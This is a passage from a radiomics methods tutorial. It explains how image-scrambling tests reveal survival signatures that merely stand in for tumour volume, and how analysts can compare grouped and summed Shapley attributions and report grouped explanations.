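A group can pass all these checks and still have the wrong name. *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen with a four-feature model of survival in lung and head-and-neck cancer. On patients outside the training data, the model had a concordance index of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This modest result seemed to show that a tumour's appearance is related to survival.

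Welch and colleagues then randomly rearranged the brightness values in the scans, which destroyed any meaningful texture but left the tumour outlines unchanged. Features from these scrambled images gave an index of 0.64 for head-and-neck cancer and 0.60 for lung cancer. Tumour volume alone reached 0.64 and correlated strongly with three of the four features. They concluded that the signature was a substitute for volume and that brightness and texture did not matter for the prediction. Brightness or texture may still make a small contribution in lung cancer, where the scrambled images gave a lower index.

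The feature definitions explain how a scrambled image can still be informative. bhklab's *Usage Guide*, the documentation for a software pipeline called READII-2-ROQC, lists a four-feature survival signature made up of energy, compactness and two versions of grey-level non-uniformity. Energy is the sum of the squared brightness values of all the tumour's voxels, or 3D image points, so a tumour with twice as many similar voxels has twice the energy. Non-uniformity counts runs, which are rows of neighbouring voxels with the same grey level. If there are $N$ runs and a share $p_i$ of them has grey level $i$, then

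$$\text{non-uniformity}=\frac{\sum_i (Np_i)^2}{N}=N\sum_i p_i^2.$$

Larger tumours contain more runs, so the feature tends to grow with volume. Scrambling changes the number of runs and the shares $p_i$, but larger tumours still have more runs.

Clustering the features could have revealed this overlap before anyone fitted a model. Energy, non-uniformity and volume would probably have joined the same cluster, a sign that the model could use one in place of another. But correlation between features is symmetric and doesn't involve survival, so the same cluster would have formed if texture predicted survival and volume were only a stand-in for it. Scrambling the images distinguishes the two explanations because it removes the texture and keeps the volume. This test still doesn't show that volume itself affects survival, because large tumours may differ in other ways, such as how far they have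 spread.

#### Repeating the test on more patients

In *An open-source foundation for head and neck radiomics*, Scott, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on RADCURE, a public collection of head-and-neck cancer scans. They extracted 1,317 features from each tumour in 2,949 patients, then extracted the same features from two scrambled versions of each scan. They tested the published four-feature model, another published model and a refitted version of the signature. The models performed similarly on real and scrambled images, and volume alone did about as well.

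The problem is common in radiomics but not universal. *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021) compared competing models on RADCURE data. The baseline radiomics model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with tumour volume, and those of an entry based on standard radiomic features had a correlation of 0.85. For the best entry that used only images, the correlation was 0.22, and this entry predicted survival better than volume did, so it must have used information other than tumour size.

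A study can also pass the volume test because of its design. *Non-invasive liver fibrosis screening on CT images using radiomics* trained models on volume alone and got areas under the curve of only 0.50 and 0.60. But the researchers measured every liver in a sphere with a radius of 1.5 cm, so volume could vary only slightly, through differences in image resolution. The result rules out volume as the explanation in this study, but we can infer little from it about studies in which readers outline whole tumours.

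#### Choosing what to scramble

*Radiomic Extraction and Analysis for DICOM Images*, the READII software package, allows more specific tests. The analyst can shuffle the existing brightness values or replace them with random ones, either in the whole image, only inside the tumour or only outside it.

Shuffling the brightness values inside the tumour destroys texture but preserves the tumour's mean brightness, variance and energy. If a model still works, it may be using brightness or size. Shuffling the whole image also mixes the tumour's values with those of the surrounding tissue. A model that still works after this is probably using the tumour's outline or a property of the whole scan. Shuffling only outside the tumour shows whether filtered features pick up information from the surrounding tissue.

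Features that describe the whole scan are easy to overlook. The feature table in *How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?* (2026), a study of 705 brain tumour patients from several cohorts, included the minimum and maximum brightness of the entire image. These numbers may reflect the scanner or the hospital, and shuffling the image does not change them. A model that works on scrambled images and clearly outperforms volume alone might be relying on such features. The analyst can test whether the feature group predicts which hospital a patient came from.

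To find which features in a group cause the problem, the analyst can use a procedure from *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020), which scanned an artificial model of the pelvis. The procedure selects features that have a rank correlation above 0.8 with a shape feature and whose values agree closely between the original and shuffled images. Both conditions are necessary. A texture feature may correlate with size because large tumours really have a different texture, but its value then changes when the image is shuffled. Mean brightness does not change when the image is shuffled inside the tumour, but it may be unrelated to size.

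The study measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which requires the original and shuffled values to be nearly equal. This can miss features that still rank tumours by size after shuffling. For example, if shuffling triples non-uniformity in every tumour, the agreement is poor but the ranking is unchanged. A rank correlation between the original and shuffled values would detect such features, and READII-2-ROQC can compute it.

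The 2020 study excludes flagged features from later models. An analyst explaining an existing model cannot exclude them, but can move them into the size group, recalculate the group scores and change the labels.

### Comparing group scores with summed scores

A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its features' individual values because of interactions or dependence, and comparing the two values can show which cause is responsible. The analyst should use the same model, patients, value function and background cases for both. If the software samples combinations of features, repeating each calculation with a new random seed can show how much the scores vary by chance. Differences within that range need no further explanation.

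| Marginal: group and summed | Conditional: group and summed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | No important difference for these patients |
| Agree | Disagree | Dependence between clusters, or near-copies in a cluster that interacts with another cluster |
| Disagree | Agree or disagree | Interactions that involve more features from one cluster than from another |

If the two methods rank the groups differently, the group score is usually the better choice for clusters of near-copies, and the summed score for separate measurements that the analyst combined only for display. When neither description clearly fits, the analyst can report both rankings.

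The comparison takes little computation when there are few groups. For the four types of MRI scan in the study by Christodoulou and colleagues, an exact group calculation needs only 16 combinations. The single-feature values are already available, so the only extra work is to add up the signed values and calculate the group scores.

### What to report

Readers can't interpret a group score without knowing how the analyst produced it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend stating the assumptions behind every attribution, including the value function, the baseline and the path for methods that use them. *Radiomics Quality Score 2.0*, an updated tool for rating radiomics studies, now also covers explainability. A grouped explanation needs some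 further details, as in this invented example:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Clustering rule | Average linkage on one minus the absolute Spearman correlation, using training patients only |
| Cutoff | 0.2, with results at 0.1 and 0.3 in an appendix |
| Groups | All features in each cluster, the lowest correlation within it and the highest correlation with another cluster |
| Value function | Marginal, with 100 background patients from the training set |
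| Aggregation rule | Group Shapley values for each patient, then the average of their absolute values |
| Repeated clustering | The cluster with volume outranked the cluster with contrast in 460 of 500 repeats |
| Retraining | Agreement between two separate halves of the patients, compared with random groups of the same sizes |
| Group size | Score of each group, compared with 20 shuffled versions after retraining |
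| Meaning of the groups | Accuracy on real images, on shuffled images and with volume alone |
| Group and summed scores | Both rankings, with the likely cause of any difference |
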